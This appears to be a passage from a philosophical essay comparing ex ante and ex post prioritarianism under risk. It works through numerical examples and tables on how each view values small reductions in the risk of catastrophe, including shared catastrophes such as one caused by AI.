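Adler thinks ex ante Pareto seems so plausible because it misleadingly resembles the Pareto principle for cases without uncertainty. In those cases, a policy that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off is clearly an improvement, because nobody's interests count against it. But a policy that raises everybody's expected level can still leave somebody worse off. Whichever way Lillian and Maya's gamble turns out, one of them will end up at 30 when she could have been at 49, and the gamble looks good for both only because nobody knows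 which of them will lose.

Adler and Sanchirico give the more realistic case of a new vaccine that benefits most people but kills the few who react badly to it. If everyone is equally likely to react, the vaccine may improve everyone's prospects, even though some people will certainly die. Suppose a prioritarian would reject the vaccine if she had a list of the people who would die, because their losses would outweigh the gains to the rest. On Adler's view, losing the list gives her no reason to change her mind, because the losses and gains are still the same.

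This argument is convincing where some people are sure to lose while others gain, but much weaker where one person bears the whole risk or everyone shares the same fate. For example, Felicia might have to choose between a certain 66 and an even chance of 100 or 36. The adviser would recommend the gamble if it was going to end at 100 and the certain 66 if it was going to end at 36. Felicia can't tell in advance which recommendation she would get, so the maxim doesn't settle the choice. Dominance doesn't settle it either, because 66 lies between the gamble's two possible results. The ex post prioritarian still prefers 66, but she needs another reason for it.

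Adler tries to extend the charge of ignorance to cases where everyone shares the same fate. Suppose one policy leaves everyone at 50, while another has a 99 percent chance of leaving everyone at 10 and a 1 percent chance of raising everyone to a very high level. If that level is above 4,010, the second policy gives everyone higher expected well-being, so ex ante Pareto favours it, although it will almost certainly turn out worse for everybody. This result is uncomfortable, but an ex post prioritarian who values well-being by its square root also accepts the second policy once the high level passes about 155,000. The example is a problem for anyone who lets a tiny chance of an enormous gain decide the matter, so it gives no special reason to reject ex ante Pareto.

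### The case for the ex ante version

Supporters of the ex ante version appeal to the prospects of the people a policy affects. If expected well-being is the right measure of how good a gamble is for someone, then a decision-maker who imposes a well-being of 49 each on Lillian and Maya, instead of the gamble, gives each of them a worse prospect than she could have had. Even if both asked for the gamble, he would have to refuse, and he could not justify the refusal to either of them by pointing to her own prospects. He could only say that one of them, he doesn't know which, would later regret the gamble.

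There is a practical argument as well. Governments make many decisions, and people who lose from one often gain from another. Nussim, in *A Policymaker's Guide to Welfarism*, grants for the sake of argument that the ex post standard is correct, but still advises most officials to evaluate policies ex ante and leave it to taxes and transfers to correct the results. One of his examples has two people, two equally likely states of the world and three policies. (Equal odds are an added assumption here, to make the averages easy.)

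| Policy | First state | Second state | Expected levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100 and 300 | 500 and 200 | 300 and 250 |
| II | 300 and 100 | 200 and 500 | 250 and 300 |
| III | 150 and 150 | 300 and 300 | 225 and 225 |

One official chooses between I and III, and another chooses between II and III. If both use the ex post formula with a priority parameter of at least 2, both choose III. If the effects of their choices add up, each of the two people gets 300 in the first state and 600 in the second. If the officials had chosen I and II instead, each person would have had 400 in the first state and 700 in the second, so both would have been better off in either state. Officials using the ex ante formula would choose I and II with any priority function.

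The officials go wrong because each looks at one policy in isolation. Someone who applied the ex post formula to the combined effects would also choose I and II. But no single office sees all the policies that affect a person's life, so Nussim has identified a real danger in applying the formula to one policy at a time. His remedy is less useful for deadly risks. Taxes and transfers can compensate people who lost money from a policy, but not someone whom it killed, and if a disaster ruins everyone at once, nobody is left to fund the compensation.

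McCarthy (2008) makes the sharpest attack on the ex post version in *Utilitarianism and Prioritarianism II*. This version adds expected utility theory to the main ideas of the priority view. McCarthy argues that it has an implication too implausible for it to be a serious competitor to utilitarianism, and that it was probably never a real alternative.

The difficulty is plainest when everyone is equally well off in each outcome. Suppose one policy gives everyone a well-being of 66 for certain, and another gives an even chance of 100 for all or 36 for all. With the square root as g, the ex post prioritarian chooses the first policy, even though it lowers everyone's expected well-being from 68 to 66. Neither fairness nor protecting some people from losing while others gain can justify this choice, because there is no inequality under either policy. People usually adopt the priority view because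 of cases like Nagel's two children, whose interests conflict. In this case nobody's interests conflict, and g acts only as a rule of caution.

Alexandrie reports that McCarthy later made this caution about risk part of the definition of prioritarianism. Under McCarthy's Priority Principle, if everyone is equally well off in every outcome, a guaranteed level of well-being halfway between a high and a low level is better than an even chance of either. Alexandrie thinks this definition is wrong because the lecture in which Parfit introduced prioritarianism was about how well-being is distributed among people and did not mention risk. If Alexandrie is right, being a prioritarian does not commit someone to this caution.

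Some ex post prioritarians will accept that we should refuse a gamble even when it is better for everyone who faces it. They can use Parfit's comparison with altitude to argue that if a life at welfare level 36 is bad enough to have a strong moral claim, it should keep that claim when everyone else is at 36 too. But this only explains why the bad outcome is very bad. They also have to explain why that justifies refusing a gamble that is better for each person, and McCarthy's objection to this is hard to answer.

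### A series of choices

Ex ante prioritarians can say in their defense that, in any single choice, they never choose an option when another would improve everyone's prospects. But Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, showed that over a series of choices they can follow one plan even though another would have given everyone higher expected wellbeing.

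The proof uses a decision tree that starts with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, we must choose between giving Alice and Bob 100 each and giving Alice 120 and Bob 81. If it lands tails, the unequal option gives Alice 81 and Bob 120 instead. We choose only after the coin has landed, so we know what each option will lead to. If we score each option by adding the square roots of the two amounts, equal shares score 20 and unequal shares score 19.95. The ex ante prioritarian therefore chooses equal shares whether the coin lands heads or tails.

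Now go back to the moment before the toss, when there are four possible plans.

| Plan | Alice's expected level | Bob's expected level | Ex ante score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares either way | 100 | 100 | 20.00 |
| Unequal shares only after heads | 110 | 90.5 | 20.00 |
| Unequal shares only after tails | 90.5 | 110 | 20.00 |
| Unequal shares either way | 100.5 | 100.5 | 20.05 |

Alice and Bob both have higher expected well-being under the last plan than under the first, but the ex ante prioritarian follows the first. This violates what Gustafsson calls the weak sequential ex ante Pareto principle, under which we should not follow a plan if another feasible plan gives everyone higher expected well-being.

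Similar examples exist for any g that flattens, not just the square root. Suppose two people start at the same level, whatever it is, and one loses some amount while the other gains slightly more. If the gain is close enough to the loss, the loss outweighs it because g flattens, so a prioritarian who knows who will lose keeps the shares equal. But if a coin decides who loses, each person's expected level rises by half the difference between the gain and the loss. In the example, the gain is 20 and the loss is 19, so each expected level rises by half a unit.

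Ex post prioritarians make the same choices after the toss, so they violate the sequential principle too. But they already prefer equal shares before the toss, scoring that plan at 20 and the unequal plan at 19.95. Ex ante prioritarians prefer the unequal plan before the toss and abandon it once the coin lands. Adler and Sanchirico also list inconsistency over time among the faults of the ex ante approach.

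One might object that the unequal plan was never available, because we could foresee that we would not stick to it. Gustafsson answers that we would fail to stick to it only because we follow the ex ante formula, which is what we are trying to assess. One might also object that nobody can intend to do what they know they won't do, but it seems possible to form such an intention, though it may be irrational.

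The ex ante prioritarian could instead be resolute, choosing the plan with the best score before the toss and following it afterwards, even if the formula then recommends something else. That satisfies the sequential principle in this case, but she has to decide which moment counts as the beginning. The coin toss comes first only because the example starts there. If each agent starts from the first choice she ever faced, the problem can return. Alice might make the choice after heads and Bob the choice after tails, each for the first time, and both would then choose equal shares. If everyone starts from the beginning of time, most of us might never have existed, and it is doubtful that a person has an expected level of well-being when she doesn't exist in some of the possible outcomes.

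Even with a suitable starting point, resolute choice has an implication that prioritarians should find troubling. Suppose the coin has landed heads. No uncertainty remains, and we could have Alice and Bob both at 100. The resolute ex ante prioritarian instead puts Alice at 120 and Bob at 81 because of what might have happened if the coin had landed tails. She knowingly chooses a benefit of 20 for Alice over a benefit of 19 for Bob, who will be worse off. Both versions of prioritarianism were supposed to favor Bob when the outcomes are known. A real government could pass a law before the toss that binds it to its plan, but Gustafsson points out that the tree contains no such option, so the ex ante prioritarian can't appeal to one there.

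Gustafsson concludes that the standard argument for preferring the ex ante version fails, because there seems to be no good reason to accept ex ante Pareto for single choices but reject it for plans. A defender might reply that once the coin has landed heads, Bob can object to being left at 81 for Alice's sake, whereas nobody could make that objection before the toss. But before the toss we already knew that somebody would be able to make it. If that person's objection counts, so does the objection of whichever of Lillian and Maya will end up at 30, which is Adler's argument against ex ante Pareto. So the ex ante prioritarian can't easily use Bob's objection without giving up ex ante Pareto, the principle that made her version attractive.

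### Worse for everyone and less equal

The ex post version also faces a problem case, which *A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism* (Ord 2015) presents as a serious counterexample to prioritarianism as a whole. Two people face a choice between two policies. The first has an even chance of leaving both at a well-being of 4 or both at 100. The second is certain to leave one at 36 and the other at 49. The first policy gives each person an expected well-being of 52, so it is better for both, and it keeps them equal whatever happens. An ex post prioritarian who sums the square roots of well-being nevertheless chooses the second, because its total is 6 + 7 = 13, while the first policy's expected total is 12.

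With the logarithm, the levels 1, 4, 8 and 16 produce the same result. Ex ante prioritarians avoid that result because both prospects are better under the first policy.

The main reply, from Adler and the philosopher Nils Holtug, is that prioritarians give inequality no weight in itself. If they already accept that they must sometimes choose what is worse for everyone in expectation, it isn't clear why they should be more troubled when the choice also increases inequality.

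Alexandrie finds this too quick. Critics of utilitarianism complain that it favours giving one person slightly more than 2 and another nothing over giving each person 1. Utilitarians could not answer this complaint by saying that they give no weight to distribution, because that is what the critics are complaining about. Ord adds that many prioritarians adopted the view to explain their preference for more equal distributions, so they have reason to be unhappy when it favours the less equal policy in a case like this.

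Still, the ex post prioritarian chooses the second policy to avoid the chance that both people end up at 4, and she accepts the smaller gap between 36 and 49 to do so. She would make the same choice without the inequality. If the second policy gave both people 42 for certain, it would score 12.96, and she would still prefer it to the gamble. So Ord's case makes the conflict with ex ante Pareto more vivid, but it adds little to the objection for someone who already accepts that conflict for risks that everyone shares. Alexandrie also shows that expected-equivalent prioritarianism chooses the gamble here, so the case doesn't refute every form of the view.

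### What the numbers measure

All these arguments take the well-being numbers as given. In *Prioritarianism and the measure of utility*, Otsuka complains that Parfit also stipulates the sizes of benefits without explaining what makes one benefit larger than another or equal to it. This matters because the priority function may turn out to describe only people's caution about risk.

Suppose a woman thinks only of her own good and is indifferent between 64 good years for certain and an even chance of 100 or 36. We could say that every good year benefits her equally, so her possible levels of wellbeing are 100, 64 and 36, and she is cautious about risk. Or we could say that her indifference shows how much the years are worth to her. In that case 64 years must lie halfway in value between 36 and 100, so her levels are really 10, 8 and 6. If everyone is like her, an ex post prioritarian who accepts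 the first description and adds the square roots of people's levels will get the same totals as a utilitarian who accepts the second and adds the levels themselves. The two will then agree about every policy, and it is hard to see what moral question still divides them.

Numbers of the second kind are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and can be derived from rational preferences among gambles. In *Antiprioritarianism*, Greaves (2015) distinguishes two theories called prioritarianism. Primitivist prioritarians apply g to quantities of well-being that they take as basic, and Technical prioritarians apply it to von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Greaves argues that the intuition that we should give priority to the worse off does not support the second theory. The example of the woman suggests why. On the utility scale, going from 36 to 64 years is as large a benefit as going from 64 to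 100, although it adds only 28 years rather than 36, so the scale already gives more weight to earlier years. Someone whose intuition was that years matter more to people who have few of them may find that the scale already reflects this, and that applying g is unnecessary.

Primitivists keep the intuition but have to say what their quantities are. John Broome has argued, on grounds of measurement, that prioritarianism is more or less meaningless. McCarthy (2006) replied in *Utilitarianism and prioritarianism I* that the commonplaces we accept about utilitarianism and prioritarianism fix the measure of a person's good. On this approach, prioritarianism has a meaning, and so does its dispute with utilitarianism. But the value of a gamble for a person is then her expected well-being, which confirms that ex post prioritarians sometimes choose what is worse for everyone in expectation.

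Otsuka accepts a measure of utility based on rational preferences and uses it to argue against prioritarians. He thinks the preferences of an ideally rational and self-interested person show how good things are for us, but don't make them good. In *Prioritarianism and the measure of utility*, a manager must decide at once whether to transfer an employee to a city or a suburb. The employee's child, who may soon become disabled, is the manager's only nephew, and the suburb gives him the higher expected utility. It would be rational for the boy to prefer the suburb, and no other child has a competing claim, so Otsuka concludes that the manager may choose it. The ex ante formula allows this choice, but the ex post formula and Parfit's combination of outcomes and prospects both forbid it.

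An ex post prioritarian could try to avoid the conflict with ex ante Pareto by denying that expected well-being measures how good a gamble is for a person. If a gamble's value for the woman is instead the average of the square roots of the good years it might give her, she is better off with 66 good years than with an even chance of 100 or 36, so choosing 66 for her no longer goes against her interests. But the view is then no different from a utilitarianism that adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The reply also works only if g matches everyone's attitude to risk, which is unlikely because some people are far more cautious than others. Adler instead defends expected well-being as the measure and accepts the conflict.

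When there is risk, no change in the scale of well-being can turn utilitarianism into ex ante prioritarianism. In Diamond's original example, a utilitarian who treats Ann and Bob alike is indifferent about the coin toss whatever scale she uses, while an ex ante prioritarian prefers to toss the coin.

Surveys often use standard gambles to measure how bad an illness or an early death is, so people's caution about risk affects the well-being levels used in the ex post formula. An analyst who applies the formula to real policies and also sets its priority parameter based on how cautious people are would count the same caution twice. She would then give too much weight to preventing the worst outcomes, even by her own standards.

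## The value of a small reduction in catastrophe risk

Whichever version of prioritarianism a government accepts after weighing the arguments about dominance and ex ante Pareto, it still has to decide how much a small cut in the risk of catastrophe is worth, and how that compares with helping people who are badly off today. We can calculate this from the formulas using three numbers for each person: her lifetime well-being u without a catastrophe, her lower lifetime well-being d with one, and the probability p of catastrophe.

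Economists use almost the same model for ordinary deadly risks. In *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) gave each person one level of well-being if she survives the period and a lower one if she dies. They defined the social value of risk reduction as the rate at which a policy's score rises as her survival probability increases.

The model is crude. A real catastrophe might kill some people, permanently harm others and spare the rest, so p is strictly the chance that this particular person ends up at d. The model also covers only the benefits of a safety measure, and leaves out the loss of well-being to whoever pays for it.

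### Deriving the three values

The person's expected level, m, is u − p(u − d). If we lower p by a small amount, m rises by that amount times u − d.

For a utilitarian, her score is simply m, so each unit of risk removed is worth

u − d

An ex post prioritarian scores her at (1 − p)·g(u) + p·g(d). Lowering p moves weight from the second term to the first, so each unit is worth

g(u) − g(d)

An ex ante prioritarian scores her at g(m). The score rises by the increase in m times the slope of g at that point, written g′(m), so each unit is worth

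(u − d)·g′(m)

These amounts are per unit of risk, where one unit is the difference between certain catastrophe and no chance of catastrophe. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 is therefore worth a thousandth as much.

Suppose again that her level is 100 without the catastrophe and 36 with it, and that g is the square root, whose slope at any level w is 1/(2√w). If the risk is 10 percent, her expected level is 93.6, where the slope is about 0.0517. The ex ante value is 64 times that slope, or about 3.31. The ex post value is 10 − 6 = 4. We can compare these two values directly because both versions use the same g and assign the same value to every certain outcome. The utilitarian value of 64 is on a different scale, so we will need a common scale before comparing it with the others.

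All three scores are sums over people, so the value of protecting a population is the sum of the values of protecting each member. Adler and colleagues note that this holds whether people's risks are independent or they would all die together. We can therefore use a model of one person to value protection against a catastrophe that would strike millions, at least under these three views.

### The crossing point

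The ex post value is the gain u − d multiplied by the average slope of g between d and u. The ex ante value is the same gain multiplied by the slope of g at m. Reducing the risk is therefore worth more under the version with the steeper slope.

The square root has an average slope of 4/64, or 0.0625, between 36 and 100. When the risk is low, m is close to 100, where the slope is only about 0.05, so the ex post value is larger. As the risk grows, m falls towards 36 and the slope rises towards 0.083. The two values are equal where the slope is 0.0625, which is when her expected level is 64 and p is 36/64, or about 0.56. Above that risk, the ex ante value is larger. The values cross only once because the slope of g keeps increasing as m falls.

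| Starting risk | Expected level | Ex post value per unit of risk | Ex ante value per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.4 | 4.00 | 3.21 |
| 0.1 | 93.6 | 4.00 | 3.31 |
| 0.5 | 68.0 | 4.00 | 3.88 |
| 0.56 | 64.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 42.4 | 4.00 | 4.91 |

Other priority functions move the crossing point only a little. With the same two levels, it is 0.58 for the logarithm and 0.63 for a priority parameter of 2. For the square root, it stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for any two levels. It is above 0.5 for the whole Atkinson family because these functions steepen at an increasing rate as the level falls, which makes the average slope between the two levels steeper than the slope halfway between them. So for anyone with at least an even chance of escaping the catastrophe, a small cut in the risk is worth more under ex post prioritarianism than under ex ante.

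Even when the risk starts above the crossing point, the ex ante prioritarian never values eliminating it more than the ex post prioritarian does. Suppose the risk is 90 percent and a policy would remove all of it. The ex post value is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The ex ante value is the rise from √42.4 to √100, which is 3.49. Cutting the risk from 90 to 50 percent is worth more ex ante (1.73 versus 1.60), but removing the remaining 50 points is worth less (1.75 versus 2.00), and the second difference is larger.

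In general, because g is concave, g(m) is at least (1 − p)·g(u) + p·g(d), so the rise from g(m) to g(u) is at most p·[g(u) − g(d)]. The two are equal only if the catastrophe was certain or impossible to begin with. Taking someone from certain catastrophe to certain safety is worth 4 on both versions, but the ex post prioritarian values every point of risk reduction equally, while the ex ante prioritarian values a point more when the risk is higher.

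### Why the starting risk matters only ex ante

Under the ex post formula, the value of a small reduction in risk does not depend on p, the initial risk. Adler and colleagues proved this for their model. They also proved that, under the ex ante version, the same reduction is always worth more for someone who starts at higher risk.

Cost-benefit analysts get a similar pattern for a different reason. They measure the value of safety by what people would pay for it, and someone who will probably die soon has little reason to hold on to her money, so she'll pay more for the same cut in risk. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect. Hammitt and Treich (2021) explain in *Fatality Risk Regulation* that ex ante prioritarians give more priority to a person in greater danger because her expected well-being is lower, not because she would pay more.

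Ex ante prioritarians therefore care how a given amount of risk is spread. If two people have the same u and d, ex ante prioritarians would rather expose both to a 10 percent risk than expose one to a 20 percent risk and the other to none. The expected number of deaths is the same either way, and ex post prioritarians are indifferent.

Ex ante prioritarians would also do more for an identified victim than for a statistical one. Suppose one person will certainly end up at 36 unless we restore her to 100. Saving her is worth 4 on both versions. Now suppose instead that we can lower the risk of ending up at 36 for each of 1,000 people from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. This also saves one person on average, and it is still worth 4 ex post, but only 3.31 ex ante. Many people feel a stronger pull to rescue a trapped miner than to fund a safety rule, and the ex ante prioritarian can justify some of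 that. But if we knew that the safety rule would save exactly one of the thousand, Adler's objection in the case of Lillian and Maya would apply too.

Dangers unrelated to the catastrophe also count, since p is the chance of ending up at d for any reason. Suppose a healthy person has a 1 percent chance of ending up at d and a seriously ill person has a 40 percent chance. If a safety measure lowers both chances by the same small amount, an ex ante prioritarian values the reduction at 3.71 per unit of probability for the ill person and 3.21 for the healthy one. An ex post prioritarian values it at 4 for each.

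At low risks, though, the starting level of risk makes little difference. The ex ante value is 3 percent higher at a risk of 10 percent than at 1 percent, and with a priority parameter of 2 it is about 13 percent higher. Two ex ante prioritarians could therefore disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent or 10 percent and still nearly agree about the value of each percentage point of risk removed. They may well disagree about how many points a given measure can remove, and that disagreement is likely to matter more.

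### Comparing risk reduction with certain help

To compare all three views, we can ask how much certain help to badly off people would be as good as a given cut in risk. Suppose these people will have lifetime well-being of 25 for sure. The square root has a slope of 0.1 there, so one unit of well-being for one of them adds 0.1 to either prioritarian score. (We assume the help is spread thinly, about one unit each, so that nobody moves far up the scale.)

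If the risk of catastrophe falls from 10 percent to 9.9 percent for each of 1,000 people, the reductions add up to one whole unit of risk. This is worth 64 units of certain help to a utilitarian, 4/0.1, or 40, to an ex post prioritarian, and about 33 to an ex ante prioritarian.

If the same money could provide 36 units of certain help, the utilitarian and the ex post prioritarian would still fund safety, while the ex ante prioritarian would help the badly off. If it could provide 50 units, only the utilitarian would fund safety. The two prioritarians are closer to each other than to the utilitarian in this example, so whether someone gives priority to the worse off matters more than which version of prioritarianism they hold.

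The result depends on how early in a person's life the catastrophe comes. In the next table, a very early death leaves her at 9 and a late one leaves her at 81.

| Level if the catastrophe happens | Utilitarian | Ex post | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (early death) | 91 | 70 | 48 |
| 36 | 64 | 40 | 33 |
| 81 (late death) | 19 | 10 | 9.6 |

For the late death, the two prioritarian values are almost the same, because the slope of the square root barely changes between 81 and 100. For the early death, the ex post value is nearly one and a half times the ex ante value. Someone who dies early ends up at 9, far worse off than the people at 25, and an ex post prioritarian gives extra weight to the part of her gain below 25. The ex ante value is lower because her expected level is still 90.9.

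This also shows why prioritarians don't always value safety less than utilitarians do. Ex ante prioritarians value it less whenever the protected people have a higher expected level than the people who would otherwise get help. For ex post prioritarians, the comparison also depends on d. Suppose the alternative is to help less badly off people, who will be at 49. Preventing the early death is then worth 98 units of help on the ex post version, compared with 91 for utilitarians and 67 on the ex ante version.

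Where we set the zero of the scale matters here, as it did for the single gamble earlier. If we add 100 to everybody's level, including that of the people at 25, the utilitarian value in the main example stays at 64, while the ex post value rises from 40 to 55 and the ex ante value from 33 to 51. The square root function is much closer to linear at these higher levels, so both prioritarians behave more like utilitarians.

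### Stronger priority for the worse off

The square root gives fairly mild priority to the worse off. The next table shows results for other values of the priority parameter γ. The starting risk is still 10 percent, and the results are again in units of certain help for people at 25.

| γ | Ex post, d = 36 | Ex ante, d = 36 | Ex post, d = 9 | Ex ante, d = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 64 | 64 | 91 | 91 |
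| 0.5 (square root) | 40 | 33 | 70 | 48 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 26 | 17 | 60 | 25 |
| 2 | 11 | 4.6 | 63 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 96 | 1.9 |

When the catastrophe leaves people at 36, giving more priority to the worse off lowers both values, because even the victims end up better off than the people at 25. The ex ante value falls faster, and by γ = 3 it is less than a quarter of the ex post value.

When the catastrophe leaves people at 9, the ex ante value falls in much the same way, but the ex post value falls and then rises. Saving someone from this catastrophe gives her 16 units between 9 and 25 and 75 units above 25. A higher γ makes the lower units count for more and the upper ones for less. With γ = 3, the 16 lower units count as much as 84 units for the people at 25, while the 75 upper units count for only 12. The total of 96 is more than the 91 a utilitarian would give.

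The choice between the two versions now matters a great deal, because with γ = 3 the ex post prioritarian values the same cut in risk about 50 times as highly as the ex ante prioritarian. Both give priority to the worst off, and the gap between their valuations grows as that priority gets stronger.

The ex post value can also become implausibly large. If the catastrophe leaves someone at level 1, preventing it is worth 99 units of certain help to a utilitarian. With γ = 2, it is worth 619 units ex post and 7.6 ex ante. As d approaches zero, the ex post value grows without limit for any γ of 1 or more. Adler and colleagues point out that the ex post formula cannot use the logarithm if a dead person's well-being is set at zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Someone who wants strong ex post priority therefore has to be careful about deaths in infancy and other lives near the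 bottom of the scale, because otherwise a tiny chance of one such life could outweigh almost any amount of help for people who are only somewhat better off.

### If survivors would live much better lives

Some people expect AI to make life far better for everyone if it doesn't cause a catastrophe. In the model, this means a higher u, with d unchanged. A utilitarian then has more reason to prevent the catastrophe, because people have more to lose. So does an ex post prioritarian, since g(u) rises whenever u does.

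For an ex ante prioritarian, a higher u has two opposite effects. The person would lose more in a catastrophe, but she also has better prospects and therefore less priority. Suppose u goes up by one unit and the risk is very low, so that her expected level is about u. The gain from avoiding the catastrophe grows by a fraction 1/(u − d). The slope of an Atkinson function at u shrinks by a fraction of about γ/u. The second effect is stronger once

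u > γ·d/(γ − 1)

provided γ is above 1. From that point on, the better life would be without a catastrophe, the less an ex ante prioritarian values each unit of risk removed. If γ is 1 or less, the first effect always wins, so long as d is above zero.

With d = 36, the turning point is 108 for γ = 1.5, 72 for γ = 2 and 54 for γ = 3. With d = 9 and γ = 2, it is only 18, so almost anyone with a decent life ahead of her is above it. A higher starting risk raises the turning point slightly. With d = 36 and γ = 2, a starting risk of 10 percent raises it from 72 to 76. The next table uses these three values and, as before, measures value in units of help that is certain to reach people at 25.

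| Level without a catastrophe | Utilitarian | Ex post | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| 76 | 40 | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 64 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 164 | 14.2 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 364 | 15.8 | 1.7 |

The ex post value always rises with u, but when γ is above 1 it approaches a ceiling, which is 17.4 in this example. An ex post prioritarian with this much concern for the worse off wants to prevent the catastrophe mainly because it leaves people at 36, and gives little weight to the very good lives they would miss. With the square root there is no ceiling, and at u = 400 the ex post value is 140 and the ex ante value is 95.

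It may seem perverse to care less about protecting people because they have more to lose. The ex ante prioritarian's reason is that people with such good prospects have a weaker claim to help than people who are sure to be at 25. She still counts a richer future as better, since her score for the whole prospect rises with u. But nobody enjoys the higher u if the catastrophe happens. Its victims end up at 36 whatever u is, and the wealth they might have had makes their loss bigger without making their lives any better. She must still treat this unrealised wealth as a reason to protect them less. That seems to me the most awkward result of the ex ante formula for risks of this kind, although it arises only if γ is above 1.

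Adler and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared rich and poor people who face the same risk. If a dead person's well-being is zero whatever she owned, reducing a richer person's risk is always worth more ex post than reducing a poorer person's. Ex ante, it's worth less whenever g curves more sharply than the logarithm. This fits the turning point above, which is at zero when d = 0.

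The result changes if prosperity also improves the lives that a catastrophe cuts short. Suppose people become richer well before any catastrophe, so that u and d rise in the same proportion. Both versions then value a reduction in risk more than before if γ is below 1, the same if γ is 1, and less if γ is above 1. When γ is 1, g is the logarithm, so doubling both levels from 100 and 36 to 200 and 72 leaves g(u) − g(d) at 1.02. Adler and colleagues use this logarithmic case to show that an ex post prioritarian can value a given cut in risk equally for everyone, whatever their wealth or starting risk. An ex ante prioritarian's valuation, by contrast, always depends on the starting risk.

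The timing of a person's good years therefore matters. Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021), in *Fair innings?*, confirm this with a model of people's whole lives. Higher past income lowers the value of reducing someone's current risk under both ex ante and ex post prioritarianism, since she has already had more. Higher future income always raises the ex post value, but it can raise or lower the ex ante value.

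Later dangers also affect the value of reducing the present risk. Suppose that someone who survives the present 10 percent risk will face a second catastrophe with a 50 percent chance, which would also leave her at 36. The utilitarian value of reducing the first risk then halves, from 64 to 32, because surviving it gives her only an even chance of reaching 100. With the square root, the ex post value also halves, from 40 to 20, but the ex ante value falls by less than half, from 33 to 20, because her worse prospects give her more priority. An ex post prioritarian can ignore the size of the risk being reduced, but must still consider what people will face if they survive it.

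## Catastrophes that strike everyone at once

Suppose each of a million people has a 1 percent chance of dying in an accident. If the accidents are unrelated, about 10,000 people will almost certainly die. If a single event would kill them all, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies and a 1 percent chance that everybody does. Each person's prospect and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases. The cases differ only in how correlated people's risks are, and an AI catastrophe is closer to the second.

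Ex ante and ex post prioritarians ignore correlation between people's risks, because they can work out their scores from each person's prospect separately. Adler shows this with three policies that give Raj and Sadie each an even chance of surviving the present period. Raj's lifetime well-being will be 100 if he survives and 36 if he dies, and Sadie's will be 144 or 64. Under the first policy they live or die together, under the second their risks are independent, and under the third exactly one of them dies. The priority function g is the square root.

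| | Both live or both die | Independent risks | Exactly one dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 172 | 172 | 172 |
| Ex ante | 18.44 | 18.44 | 18.44 |
| Ex post | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Expected-equivalent | 85 | 83 | 81 |

### One level for each outcome

The last row uses Fleurbaey's expected-equivalent prioritarianism, which replaces each outcome by the equal level that would be just as good. When Raj and Sadie both live, their levels are 100 and 144. The square roots are 10 and 12, which average 11, so this outcome is as good as both of them having 121. The same steps give 49 if both die and 81 if only one does, whichever one it is. The score is the expected value of these levels. With n people, and with g⁻¹ as the function that undoes g, it is

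Σₓ p(x) · g⁻¹( (1/n) · Σᵢ g(wᵢ(x)) )

For two people and the square root, the equivalent level is their average level minus a penalty for inequality equal to a quarter of the squared difference between their square roots. If Raj dies and Sadie lives, their levels are 36 and 144, so the average is 90 and the penalty is 9. In each of the other three outcomes, the penalty is 1. Average expected well-being is 86 under all three policies, so the scores differ only because the expected penalty is 1 when Raj and Sadie live or die together, 3 when their risks are independent and 5 when exactly one of them dies.

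Fleurbaey wanted a rule that respects dominance and also accepts a gamble that is better for everyone when they are all sure to end up as well off as each other. He proved that if such a rule also prefers one riskless outcome to another whenever everyone is better off in it, the rule must rank policies by the expected value of their equivalent levels. Utilitarianism is one such rule, with average wellbeing as the equivalent level. Others give great weight to reducing inequality.

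If everyone is at the same level in an outcome, there is no penalty, and the equivalent level is that level. Suppose a catastrophe with a 10 percent chance of happening would leave everyone at 36 instead of 100. The expected-equivalent score is 93.6, and removing the risk adds 6.4, which equals the gain in average expected well-being. A shared catastrophe therefore gets no priority weight, however fast g flattens. If instead 10 percent of a large population were sure to die, the score would be 92.16, and preventing these deaths would add 7.84.

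### One person's gamble, shared by everyone

Otsuka and Voorhoeve would let a stranger do what is best in expectation for a single patient. Bovens (2014), in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, explains that they would say the same about two people who are sure to share a fate, since this only doubles the number of people. The competing claims view implies the same, because nobody will end up worse off than anyone else.

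Bovens compares several ways of giving two people each an even chance of a good or a bad result. In one, a coin toss decides whether both do well or both do badly, and in another, it decides which of them does well. The next table uses 100 for living and 36 for dying. For each coin toss, it gives the level that would be equally good if both people were guaranteed it.

| | Both live or both die | Exactly one dies |
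|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 68 | 68 |
| Ex ante | 68 | 68 |
| Expected-equivalent | 68 | 64 |
| Ex post | 64 | 64 |

The ex post prioritarian gives extra weight to a shared catastrophe, but no more than to the same deaths spread across different outcomes. Bovens helps to explain why by separating the concern that some people will be worse off than others in the same outcome from the concern that the whole group will do badly in some outcome. The first concern makes it better for people to share the same fate, and the second makes it worse. A planner who judges outcomes first and gives both concerns equal weight is indifferent between the two coin tosses.

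This also works for Raj and Sadie. If they share a fate, the equivalent levels are 121 and 49, and taking square roots again gives 11 and 7, which average 9. If exactly one of them dies, the equivalent level is 81, whose square root is also 9. The ex post score is the same in both cases because the penalty for risking a bad outcome exactly offsets the penalty for inequality within an outcome.

Bovens disagrees with Otsuka and Voorhoeve about how much a planner should respect people's expected well-being. He thinks good people find it harder to get over losing a gamble they took for someone else than one they took for themselves, so a planner may choose more cautiously for others than they would for themselves. But this reason depends on how the planner would feel afterwards, so it doesn't apply if the catastrophe kills her too. Bovens also claims only that caution is permissible, so his argument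 can excuse an ex post prioritarian's choice without showing that everyone else should make it.

### Old and young, rich and poor

Even if a catastrophe kills everyone, it doesn't leave everyone equally badly off. Old people may already have had long, good lives, while children will have had only a few years. Rich and poor people will also have had different lives. The table gives three examples, each with two groups of equal size, and again uses the square root.

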